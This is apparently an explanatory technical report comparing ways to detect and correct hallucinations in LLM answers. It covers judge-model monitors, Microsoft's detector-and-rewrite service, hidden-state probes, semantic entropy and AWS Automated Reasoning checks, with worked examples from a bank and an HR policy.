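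A judge model's bias toward its own family may be weaker in hallucination detection than in ranking answers by overall quality, because checking a claim against a document leaves less room for taste. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) offers some support. It compared a Gemini judge with human annotators on 150 examples and found close agreement, with no sign that the judge favoured its own family. The sample is small, though, and a company can easily reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a different family than the model it checks.

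Some judges also prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a length bias of +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where zero means no preference. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a slight preference for concise answers. This bias matters most when a team uses a judge to choose between two versions of its assistant, because the wordier version may win without being more accurate.

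Judge models can nevertheless agree closely with people. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with human annotators on 80% to 95% of claims. About half the claims in those samples were unsupported, so the figures are weak evidence of precision when errors are rare. GPT-5.2 also flagged 12 claims that one annotator accepted, apparently because it applied the written definition of an overstatement more strictly, which shows how much an error count can depend on the judge's instructions.

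### After the customer has read the answer

Datadog's check adds no delay, because it runs on the trace after the application has sent the answer. Eom and Biswas say that a flag appears "within minutes". By then, the customer with the couch has read that the return costs $50 and may have booked the return. The trace can identify the customer, but someone at the shop has to notice the flag and get in touch.

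Datadog's marketing page *AI Agent Observability* promises to catch inaccurate responses "before they reach users". Tests before release can do this, and a fix can protect later users, but the person who received the flagged answer has already seen it. Langfuse, a competitor with a similar product, is more candid. Its page *Hallucination detection for LLM apps* says that its checks cannot block a bad answer and that a company that needs blocking must build it into its own application.

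Companies can save money by judging only a sample of their answers. Datadog's *Custom LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluators* gives 10% as an example, and Langfuse considers 5% to 10% usually enough to see the trend. If the bank judged a random 10% of its answers with Datadog's prompt, it would flag about 167 of the month's 2,000 hallucinations. It would not check the about 1,800 hallucinations outside the sample, so sampling helps measure errors but does little for the customers who receive them.

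Langfuse also suggests running simple code on every answer and sending the suspicious ones to the judge. One such check flags answers containing numbers that do not appear in the context. It would catch the $50 fee with almost no computation, but it would also flag the correct total of $45 for closing a bank account and transferring the balance, because the fee schedule lists only $25 and $20.

Customers can set alerts for when results get worse, but the judge's false alarms make those alerts insensitive. In a 10% sample, the bank judges about 333 answers a day and flags about 45. If the hallucination rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the daily count would rise only to about 50, which is within the normal variation of about six either way. The change would be clear over a full month, or sooner with a more precise judge.

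Datadog can automatically send flagged traces to employees for review. According to Datadog's *Automation Rules*, this is limited to 5% of the matching traces, and the queue pauses when it holds 1,000. With the bank's 10% sample, employees would receive about 67 flagged answers a month, and about eight of those would contain real errors. *Annotate traces to improve LLM quality with Datadog Agent Observability*, by Hoover and Potts, says that 100 to 200 labelled traces are often enough to improve a judge meaningfully. Those traces should include some answers that the judge passed.

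A team can also use the flagged cases to test changes. As Hoover, Tulla Lizardi and colleagues describe in *Define, run, and scale custom LLM-as-a-judge evaluations in Datadog*, the team can save the cases as a test set, change the prompt or model, run both versions on the same questions and release the better one. Langfuse recommends having a reviewer add a corrected answer to each case. Without these corrections, the same judge both chooses the test cases and grades the answers, and the team might change answers that were already right.

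### Microsoft's detectors

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented the second service in *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* at NAACL, a language technology conference. The paper lists them all as Microsoft employees. They built the service to catch errors that can be found by checking a source document, and tested it mainly on summaries.

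The service runs three detectors on each text:

- Named entity recognition finds names, dates, places and similar items, and flags those that do not appear in the source. It would catch an invented name but not an answer that swapped the bank's two fees, since both amounts are in the schedule. In a sample that Wang and colleagues sorted by hand, new entities accounted for only 5% of the errors that contradicted the source.
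- An NLI model, which they trained further on longer documents, compares the source with the text.
- Span-based detection scores each token, much as HaluGate's Detector does. GPT-4 supplied the training labels by marking hallucinated words.

Their results feed into a gradient-boosted decision tree, which is a series of small trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. It produces a single score for how likely the text is to contain a hallucination. Wang and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4.

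On an internal benchmark of 1,400 summaries, named entity recognition had an F1 of 44.1%, the NLI model 56.4% and span-based detection 63.7%. GPT-4 scored 63.1% as a judge, so the small span-based model did as well as the large one that had produced its training labels. The span-based model took 1.3 seconds and GPT-4 took 7.9. On SummaC, a public benchmark, GPT-4 scored slightly higher, at 81.2% against 79.9%. The paper gives no benchmark score for the decision tree, so it does not show how much combining the detectors improves on span-based detection alone.

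### Rewriting on live traffic

Microsoft first used the service only to block flagged text, and later added rewriting by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues tried two rewriting prompts. One had GPT-4 analyse and rewrite the whole text, which corrected 66.0% of hallucinations and took 587 output tokens on average. The other had it rewrite only the hallucinated sentences, which corrected 44.7% and took 130 tokens. They preferred the second because it was faster and cheaper. GPT-4 also judged whether each correction had worked.

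The only human-checked test covered 630 bullet points from summaries. The service flagged 25, and an independent annotator confirmed 15 as hallucinations, a precision of 60%. With so few flags, the true precision could plausibly be from about 40% to 77%. Rewriting fixed 10 of the 15 hallucinations. The paper does not report how rewriting changed the 10 points flagged in error, or how many errors the service missed among the 605 points it did not flag.

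Wang and colleagues report a precision above 80% on live traffic, using GPT-4 to judge which flags were correct. Because the decision tree was also trained on GPT-4's labels, this figure partly measures how well the tree reproduces GPT-4's judgments. The human result is probably a better measure of accuracy.

Over a month of live traffic, the version that only blocked flagged outputs withheld 3.2% of all outputs. Adding rewriting cut this to 0.58%. Microsoft had already set its threshold to favor high precision over recall so that blocking would be rare. Rewriting did not lengthen the wait for most users, since only 3.2% of outputs needed it, but the 98th-percentile delay rose from 2.4 seconds to about 7.

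The service evidently checks rewritten text again, since its design includes a verification step after rewriting and the 0.58% is the share of outputs that remained blocked. The paper does not explain how this step works, but it must miss some failures. Of every 100 flagged outputs, the service blocks about 18 and delivers 82. If the human test is representative, 60 of the 100 contain real errors and rewriting fixes 40, which leaves 20 bad outputs, so at least two reach users. At the lower limits Microsoft reports for live traffic, 80% precision and 50% successful rewriting, at least 22 would reach users uncorrected.

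The table shows how differently the two designs would treat the bank's 100,000 answers. It assumes that Datadog's judge checks 10% of them and that Microsoft's service flags answers at the same rate as it did on its own traffic.

| | Datadog's monitor | Microsoft's service |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 10,000, after delivery | 100,000, before delivery |
| Calls to language models | 20,000, half of them to a smaller model | About 3,200, for rewriting |
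| Other computing | Little | Three detectors on every answer |
| Added delay | None | About 1 second for most users, 7 or more for the slowest 2% |
| After a flag | Alerts, human review and later tests | A rewritten answer, or none |

### What rewriting does to correct text

Rewriting can fail even when the detector is right, and after a false alarm the model tries to correct a statement that was already correct. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared rewriting with two simpler repairs on 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged. They split each answer into claims, and a language model scored how well the source supported each one. They then deleted the low-scoring claims, replaced them with words from the source, or had a model rewrite them.

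In one example, an answer stated that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the possible 15-year term but not the date. Deleting the statement removed both facts, while rewriting it produced "She could face 15 years in prison." Three judge models then assessed the repaired answers.

| Repair | Claims kept | Answers still flagged by Qwen | By Llama | By Gemma |
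|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges rank the repairs in the same order, but their estimates of the error rates differ so much that only the ranking is reliable. Deletion ranks first partly because a shorter answer contains fewer claims that could be wrong. If deletion removed the bank's $20 transfer fee from an answer, a second check for unsupported claims would not detect the omission. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore recommends measuring how much of the supported content remains as well as how many claims become supported.

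False alarms caused much of the damage. Only 40% of the claims that the scoring model marked as unsupported overlapped with an error that human annotators had found. As a result, the repairs changed 83.5% of the answers that the annotators had considered clean. Mulakkayala and colleagues checked each proposed rewrite for overall support and for numbers, dates and names missing from the source, and rejected 773 of 1,686. This check protects against new fabrications but doesn't prevent a rewrite from needlessly removing a true claim.

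In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) followed individual claims through up to three rounds of checking and rewriting. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, and a smaller model compared each claim with medical guidelines. The researchers reviewed all 606 of the smaller model's initial objections and found that 284 (47%) concerned real hallucinations and 235 were plain mistakes by the smaller model.

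Rewriting introduced errors despite repeated checking. Of the 49 real errors still flagged in the final answers, rewriting had introduced 17. The checking model had wrongly rejected 75 distinct correct claims, and rewriting turned 15 of them into new errors. Others became vaguer until the checking model accepted them. How often rewriting does harm also depends on the rewriting model. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026), a small Llama model introduced new contradictions at about twice the rate of the others.

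Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this figure includes only errors that the checking model still flagged. A doctor's review of 100 claims that the model had accepted suggests that about 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. That would be about 450 errors across 1,920 answers, or nearly one for every four answers, although the sample is small and the plausible range is 95 to 963 errors. The errors the doctor found were mostly slight, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

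A second judge could approve each objection before the service rewrites an answer. When Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review the objections, it disagreed with 45.5% of those that had led to a harmful rewrite. Requiring its approval might therefore have prevented nearly half of these rewrites, but it would also have left 18% of the real hallucinations uncorrected. Because GPT-5.4 had written the original answers, some of its disagreement may have come from bias toward its own answers, so a judge from another model family would provide a better test.

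## Grounding Probes and rival detectors: sampling, hidden states and their cost

A detector that compares answers with a source can't check an answer the model gives from memory. Other detectors look for signs of uncertainty in the model, even when the answer is worded confidently. Some have the model answer the same question repeatedly and measure how much the answers vary. Others examine the numbers that a network computes as it processes the text.

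### Asking the same question ten times

Suppose the bank's assistant has no fee schedule, and a customer asks what it costs to close an account. The system has the model answer ten times, choosing each word with some randomness so the answers can differ. Seven answers give $25, two give $40 and one gives no fee. The wording varies even among the seven, so an NLI model groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each entails the other.

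Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over these groups. If group k contains a share p_k of the answers, then

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this gives 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings give ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and ten answers with the same meaning give 0. The system flags the answer if the entropy is above a threshold.

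In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) compared six detection methods on 600 answers from small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for hallucinations, because the models repeated common misconceptions consistently and gave correct answers in more varied forms. Even after Cherif reversed the scores, the AUROC was only 0.527. The small number of samples probably also hurt performance. Five sampled answers can split into groups in only seven combinations of sizes, so the entropy has only seven possible values, and many correct and hallucinated answers tie.

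Sampling is also slow, because the model has to write every extra answer. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) timed semantic entropy for *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 16 detectors, using a small Llama model on a high-end graphics processor. With five extra answers, each question took 4.44 seconds, of which comparing the answers took less than a tenth of a second.

Perplexity took 4.5 seconds for all 100 questions. It needs only one answer and the probability p that the model gave to each token in it:

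perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and less probable answers have higher values.

Generating the extra answers in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. If each of five extra answers takes 3,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, sampling for 100,000 questions would cost about $4,000 at the median token prices used earlier for a judge call, compared with $1,600 for the judge. Discounts for repeated input would narrow the gap.

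### Probes on the model that writes the answer

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a token belongs to a hallucination. The simplest probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), the same formula as HaluGate's Detector. But the probe takes h from the model writing the answer, so h can carry information about how familiar the subject was from training.

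In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations. They collected more than 20,000 prompts about people, court cases, scientific topics and references, and had models write long answers. Every prompt asked for as many specific details as possible, which encourages a model to invent some.

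Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the names, dates and similar items in each answer and searched the web for evidence. It labelled each item as supported, not supported or lacking enough information, and the researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. Training adjusts w and b so that tokens in hallucinated items get high scores. It treats all tokens in a marked phrase alike at first, then gradually gives more weight to the highest-scoring token, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

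The labels contain many mistakes. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a test on Wikipedia passages with inserted errors, the labelling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged items as errors. It can also label a real but obscure court case as hallucinated if the search finds too little about it. Some of the probes' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels, and a probe may have learned to flag obscurity.

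On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Adding small trainable components to the model raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. These components can change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues penalised such changes during training.

The simple probe adds almost no computation, since the model produces the hidden states anyway. It also scores each token as the model writes it, so a system can stop a streamed answer when the risk gets too high, which HaluGate cannot do.

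A bank that rents a closed model cannot use such a probe on it. But the same study found that probes trained on one model could also detect hallucinations in text written by other models, which suggests that the bank could run the closed model's answers through a small open model and probe that model instead.

### Grounding Probes: a second model reads the answer

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) built such a detector for answers based on retrieved documents. Kovács and Recski also developed LettuceDetect, so the comparisons below are with their earlier tool.

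A separate language model, the observer, reads the documents, the question and the finished answer in one pass without generating text. The probe averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens from a layer near the middle of the observer. It leaves out the documents' tokens, which are the same whether or not the answer is faithful. The documents still affect the result because each answer token's hidden state depends on the text before it.

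The largest observer produces 5,120 numbers per token, which is a lot for a probe trained on only 15,090 answers. When the probe used all 5,120 numbers, it separated good from bad training answers almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.9995) but reached only 0.80 on new answers. Compressing the average to 512 numbers raised the AUROC on new answers to 0.894. A stronger penalty on large weights worked slightly better still, but it required a search for the right setting.

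The training answers came from RAGTruth, with its human annotations reduced to one label per answer, and the test set has 2,700 answers. Fitting a probe took less than an hour. The F1 scores in the table use a threshold of 0.5, and all times are for an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, base | 0.840 | 0.751 | 53 ms |
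| LettuceDetect, large | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.888 | 0.755 | 120 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
| LettuceDetect, large, with 3B probe | 0.915 | 0.809 | 81 ms, derived |
| LettuceDetect, large, with 14B probe | 0.924 | 0.820 | 198 ms, derived |

The probes rank answers better than LettuceDetect but have lower F1 scores than its large version. Averaging the two detectors' scores works better than using either alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. On news summaries, the 14B probe has an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.746 for LettuceDetect, but LettuceDetect is slightly ahead on descriptions of structured data. LettuceDetect can also mark the doubtful words, whereas the probe gives only one score for the whole answer.

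Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer directly whether any part of the answer lacked support. The resulting AUROCs ranged from 0.418 to 0.728, and each was at least 0.166 lower than that of the probe on the same observer's hidden states. They tried only one untuned prompt, so a better one would probably close some of the gap. Still, a small model's hidden states seem to hold considerable information that its yes-or-no verdicts don't reflect.

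The derived times assume that the two detectors run at once on separate processors, so the user waits only for the slower one. In a test on two A100s in one machine, the wait was 1.33 times the derived figure. At that ratio, the most accurate combination takes about 263 ms. Running the same two detectors one after the other on a single processor would take 279 ms, so the second A100 saves only about 16 ms. Both delays are a small fraction of the seconds that sampling takes. However, the observer needs the complete answer and so, like HaluGate, prevents streaming.

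The pooled results make the method look better than it would in a company with one assistant. RAGTruth's answers come from six models, whose hallucination rates range from 9% to 56%, so a detector can raise its pooled AUROC by giving higher scores to answers from the models that hallucinate more. When Rathmayr and colleagues scored each model's answers separately, the average AUROC of the best combination fell from 0.924 to 0.896.

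The default threshold works badly when hallucinations are rarer than in the test set as a whole. The 14B probe's F1 was only 0.40 on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which contain a hallucination. For example, a detector would get that score if it caught 60% of the hallucinations and 70% of its flags were wrong. Combining the probe with LettuceDetect raised F1 to between 0.56 and 0.58.

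The probe cuts off its input after 4,096 tokens, so if the source is long, it could lose the answer, which comes last. None of the test inputs was long enough to cause this. The observer must also run at the same numerical precision as in training. When the researchers accidentally used a different precision, AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.16. They have not tested the compressed versions of models that companies often run to save memory.

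### Rival methods on other tasks

OpenHalDet covers 17 datasets, including maths, code, tool use and questions that models answer from memory. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B. "Stated confidence" is the number the model outputs when prompted to rate its confidence. SAPLMA is a probe on the hidden states of the model that generated the answer.

| Task | Stated confidence | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | SAPLMA |
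|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Summaries | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Maths | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Code | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Tool use | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

Perplexity beats semantic entropy on five of the six tasks and uses about a hundredth of the compute. Semantic entropy probably does badly on maths and retrieved documents because the answers are long. Two correct solutions can take different steps, so neither entails the other. The NLI model then puts them in separate groups, which makes the entropy high whether or not the solutions are right.

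SAPLMA leads on all six tasks, but Li and colleagues trained it on labelled answers from the same dataset they tested it on, while the other three methods use no labels. CCS, which also reads hidden states, uses labels only to decide which end of its scale means "hallucination". It averages 0.57 across all the datasets, against 0.73 for perplexity and 0.78 for SAPLMA. Access to the network is therefore of limited use without labelled examples, which a company would have to pay people to produce for its own traffic.

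Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label which answers were hallucinations. They also used the test data to choose whether high or low values of each score indicate hallucination, so no method can fall below 0.5. A detector with a result of 0.51 could therefore do slightly worse than chance in use. One of the two code datasets has only 33 test answers, and the 95% interval for perplexity on that dataset runs from 0.30 to 0.77 for a smaller Llama model.

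### What an AUROC means for live traffic

Cherif's best method, with an AUROC of 0.688, was self-evaluation, in which the model rates its own claims from 1 to 10. To save computing, Cherif designed a router that estimates the risk of each answer from features such as its length and the complexity of the question. The router sends the 40% of answers with the lowest risk to an NLI model, 25% to a method that compares five sampled answers, and 35% to self-evaluation. By Cherif's count, this reduces the average number of passes through the language model from five to three, while AUROC falls to 0.634.

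The 0.634 is an estimate. It equals the average of the three methods' AUROCs, weighted by the share of answers each receives:

0.40 × 0.584 + 0.25 × 0.638 + 0.35 × 0.688 = 0.634.

Cherif calls this figure an upper bound. The real figure could be lower because the three methods score on different scales but must share one threshold. Rathmayr and colleagues had this problem when they sent only LettuceDetect's uncertain cases to a probe, and the best achievable F1 fell by 0.026 to 0.042.

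The router's reduction in computation is also doubtful. Cherif counts five passes for self-evaluation, although the method as described has the model rate a single answer. If self-evaluation needs only one pass, the router averages 1.6 passes, which is more than using self-evaluation for everything.

A drop from 0.688 to 0.634 sounds small, but its effect on the bank can be estimated. Suppose that the scores of good and bad answers follow two bell curves of equal width. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, recall at a false positive rate of 5% is

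Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 1.645).

The table applies this to the bank's month of 100,000 answers, 2,000 of them bad. Every detector in it wrongly flags 4,900 good answers.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | Bad answers caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherif's router | 0.634 | 12% | 250 | 5% |
| Self-evaluation | 0.688 | 17% | 340 | 7% |
| 14B Grounding Probe | 0.894 | 55% | 1,100 | 18% |
| Probe with LettuceDetect | 0.924 | 65% | 1,300 | 21% |
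| The same, on GPT-4's answers | 0.872 | 48% | 970 | 17% |

On this estimate, the router catches more than a quarter fewer hallucinations than self-evaluation. Neither would be much use to the bank, since even self-evaluation misses five out of six. The probe results come from a different benchmark with stronger models, so the table shows what each AUROC would mean in practice but doesn't rank the methods fairly.

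Real scores may not follow bell curves, in which case two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently. Imagine one that catches 60% of hallucinations at a false positive rate of 5% and improves slowly as the threshold loosens. Another catches only 15% at that rate but 94% at a rate of 40%. If straight lines join these points, both have an AUROC of about 0.78. With 4,900 false alarms a month, the bank would catch 1,200 hallucinations with the first detector and 300 with the second. To catch 94% with the second, the bank would have to flag 39,200 good answers a month, which no review team could handle.

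For this reason it is more useful to report recall at a fixed, low false positive rate. *HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this at 5% and 10% for a detector that samples ten answers and scores patterns in their hidden states. However, its numbers are unreliable. For Mistral-7B's answers on RAGTruth, recall at the 5% rate is 59.21% in one table and 69.21% in another. Three models also have identical results, to two decimal places, on two different datasets. The format is still worth copying, because a bank can work out how many false alarms its staff can handle and then compare detectors at that level.

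A fixed false positive rate is also fairly easy to set, because it requires only good answers, which are plentiful. If employees confirm 400 good answers from the bank's own traffic, the bank can put the threshold at the score that 20 of them exceed. The true false positive rate will then probably be between 3% and 7%. Measuring recall takes far more reading, because at an error rate of 2%, employees would have to read about 5,000 answers to find 100 hallucinations.

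### New subjects and newer models

Rathmayr and colleagues tested their RAGTruth-trained probes on HaluEval, a benchmark not used in training. AUROC stayed at 0.837–0.943 for question answering. It dropped to 0.682–0.804 for dialogue, which RAGTruth doesn't contain, and to 0.643–0.704 for summaries, even though RAGTruth includes them. Training on the right type of task is evidently not enough, so a company can't assume that a probe that works on RAGTruth's summaries will also work on the company's own.

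In the study of invented names and dates, probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but training on short answers was not enough for long ones. The probes also detected wrong answers to maths problems, although they were trained only on names, dates and similar items.

Thresholds transfer worse than rankings. Cherif set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to others, averaging the results over the six methods. Thresholds set on TruthfulQA, where the small models got 93% of the answers wrong, had an average F1 of 0.85 there and 0.06 on a set of school science questions, where the models got 2.5% wrong. Even the 0.85 is lower than the score from flagging every answer, which gives an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of wrong answers, or 0.96 for TruthfulQA.

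To test the probes on unfamiliar models, Rathmayr and colleagues retrained them without answers from one of the six answer-writing models, then tested them on that model's answers. On average, AUROC hardly changed, and they put the possible loss at about 0.02. This is good evidence that a probe can handle an unfamiliar model of the same generation, but all six models date from 2023. The weaker results on GPT-4's answers suggest that detection gets harder as models improve, perhaps because the remaining errors are subtler. But only 42 of those answers contained a hallucination, so the AUROC of 0.872 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.93.

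Scores for probes on the writing model's own hidden states vary more from one model to another. On answers from retrieved documents in OpenHalDet, a probe called PRISM scored 0.80 with Llama 3.1 8B and another called MIND scored 0.65. With Qwen3 8B, PRISM scored 0.60 and MIND 0.79. A company that picked PRISM for its Llama assistant and later switched to Qwen would have to retrain the probe anyway, and on these scores MIND would then be the better choice.

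None of these five studies tests a frontier model from 2026. The bank could still use a Grounding Probe to check one, since the observer needs only the text, and could keep the same probe when it changes assistants. It should set the threshold again after each change, using confirmed good answers from the new assistant, because a different writing style can shift the scores even if the error rate stays the same.

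## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: testing answers against written rules

The detectors described so far rely on a model's estimate of whether an answer is wrong. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells Automated Reasoning checks, which try to prove whether an answer follows from a company's written rules. AWS previewed the checks in 2024 and released them in August 2025 as part of Bedrock Guardrails, its safety filters for language models. The checks need only text, so a company can also use them on answers from other vendors' models.

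### Turning a policy into rules

The company first uploads a document, such as a staff handbook. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the AWS team's paper by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the next steps. Software splits the document into passages, and a language model rewrites each rule-like statement in SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic. The model also defines the variables the rules need, each with a type: true or false, a whole number, a decimal number, or one choice from a fixed list. The software then merges variables that mean the same thing and combines the rules into one set.

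Suppose the handbook grants parental leave only to full-time employees who have worked there for more than 12 months. This needs three variables (full-time, months and eligible) and two rules:

1. If full-time and months > 12, then eligible.
2. If not full-time or months ≤ 12, then not eligible.

People can review the rules before anyone relies on them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a "fidelity report" that links every rule to its source sentences and scores how completely and accurately the rules represent the document. For reviewers who can't read SMT-LIB, fixed templates translate each rule into plain English, so a language model cannot introduce new mistakes at that point.

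In *Test an Automated Reasoning policy*, AWS recommends two kinds of test. The first uses generated scenarios to test the rules alone. For example, a reviewer decides whether a part-time employee with 30 months' service could be eligible. The second uses sample questions and answers to test whether the software translates ordinary language correctly.

### Checking an answer

When the assistant answers a question, several language models independently translate the exchange into premises (the facts it takes as given) and claims (what the answer asserts). An and colleagues use three models, and by default all three translations must agree in meaning. A solver, a program that works out whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions, then checks the translation against the rules. It tests whether a claim follows from the rules and premises by looking for values that fit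 both but make the claim false, and if none exist, the claim follows.

An employee writes, "I work full-time and I've been here for 18 months. Can I take parental leave?" The assistant says yes. The premises are full-time = true and months = 18, and the claim is eligible = true. Rule 1 makes the claim true, so the result is Valid.

A second full-time employee has worked there for three months and is also told yes. That answer contradicts rule 2, so the result is Invalid, with rule 2 listed as the violated rule.

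The third employee writes only, "I've been here for two years." The assistant again says yes, but nobody has mentioned working hours. The claim is true if the employee works full-time and false otherwise, so the result is Satisfiable. The solver returns one scenario where the claim is true and one where it is false. The assistant can use the difference between them to ask whether the employee works full-time.

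Automated Reasoning checks have seven possible results. The recommended actions come from AWS's concepts page and its guide for developers, *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*.

| Result | Meaning | What the application should do |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules and premises | Send the answer, log the proof, and look for parts that the check did not translate |
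| Invalid | The claim contradicts the rules | Rewrite the answer using the violated rules; block it if several attempts fail |
| Satisfiable | The claim is true in some circumstances and false in others | Add the missing conditions, ask the user, or send the answer with a caveat |
| Impossible | The premises contradict each other or the rules, or the rules conflict | Ask the user to clarify; if the question makes sense, look for a fault in the rules |
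| Translation ambiguous | The models disagreed about the meaning | Ask the user to clarify, or improve the descriptions of the variables |
| Too complex | The text exceeds the processing limits | Split it up, or tell the user that the system could not verify the answer |
| No translations | Some or all of the text matches no variable | Send off-topic content unchecked, or use another filter for it |

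The check itself never blocks an answer, so the company's developers have to program these actions. AWS tells them to act on the worst result when an answer produces several. In AWS's sample code, "no translations" ranks better than Valid. An answer with one proven claim and one unchecked claim therefore counts as Valid overall, unless the developers also look at the list of untranslated claims.

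Developers can also leave the check off by accident. The guide describes three ways to call it, and in two of them the check runs only if developers tag the relevant text. If they don't, the request still succeeds, and the only sign that the check didn't run is a usage counter that reads zero.

### Errors that the proof doesn't catch

The solver's step is mathematically sound, but it starts from rules and translations that language models wrote. If either is wrong, the solver's conclusion can be wrong too.

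The model can introduce a mistake when it extracts the rules. Suppose the handbook says, "Full-time employees with more than 12 months' service get parental leave." Most people would take this to exclude everyone else, but a literal translation gives only rule 1, which is also the only rule in AWS's version of this example. Without rule 2, the three-month employee could still qualify in some other way. The check then labels the wrong "yes" Satisfiable instead of Invalid, and an application that sends Satisfiable answers with a caveat would send it.

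A wrong boundary is harder to notice. Suppose the handbook grants leave to employees with "at least 12 months" of service, but the rules require more than 12. An employee with exactly 12 months is entitled to leave under the handbook, yet the check would rate the answer "no" as Valid and cite rule 2 as proof.

An and colleagues found a real error in the rules a model extracted from Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first states that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions later. The model turned the general statement into a rule without exceptions. When a test question described a passenger whom the airline had refused to board, one rule denied the refund and another granted it, so the result was Impossible. This contradiction exposed the mistake, but the wrong boundary in the leave policy would not cause a contradiction.

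Some documents have no single correct translation. The same airline policy offers a refund for delays of at least five hours but leaves unclear whether passengers who still flew can claim it. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) warns that a model may choose one reading of an ambiguous requirement without flagging the ambiguity. Only someone with authority over the policy can decide which reading is correct.

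Even if the rules are perfect, the models can mistranslate an answer. AWS warns that if the description of the "months" variable is vague, the models may not convert "2 years" to 24 months. If all three models record months = 2 for a full-time employee, the check marks the correct answer, "yes", as Invalid and the wrong answer, "no", as Valid with the highest possible confidence score. Requiring the models to agree catches a mistake only if they don't all make it.

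The result can depend on which variable the models choose. In the bank example, "It costs $25" is Valid if the models map it to the closing fee, but Invalid if they map it to the total cost of closing the account and moving the money, which is $45.

Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), all but one of whom work at AWS, still call accurate translation into logic "a fundamental challenge" in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*. Their best model correctly translated 44% of the problems in a logic benchmark on the first attempt, and 55% at least once in ten attempts. The model has only seven billion parameters, so the commercial service probably does better, but the benchmark problems are worded far more tidily than customers' messages.

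One way to look for translation errors is to translate the logic back into English, translate that into logic again, and have a solver compare the two logic versions. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett tested this on Texas statutes in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. A match is evidence that the translation is faithful, but not proof.

### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), did not explain how AWS had measured that accuracy. Three months later, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) reported a "soundness" of 99.2% in the first version of the team's paper. The later version, by An and colleagues, reports 99.4%.

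Soundness is defined as

1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked).

The test used 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents, and 377 of the answers were correct. The researchers made most of the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for instance by removing a condition or changing a yes to a no. They ran each pair three times, for 1,689 decisions, using rules that no person had reviewed. The check approved correct answers 169 times and wrong answers 10 times. Soundness, the share of all decisions that did not approve a wrong answer, was therefore 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%.

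A system that approves nothing would get a perfect score on this measure. For comparison, the last two rows of the table show the results of two trivial policies, calculated from the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy here has its usual meaning, the share of all decisions that were right.

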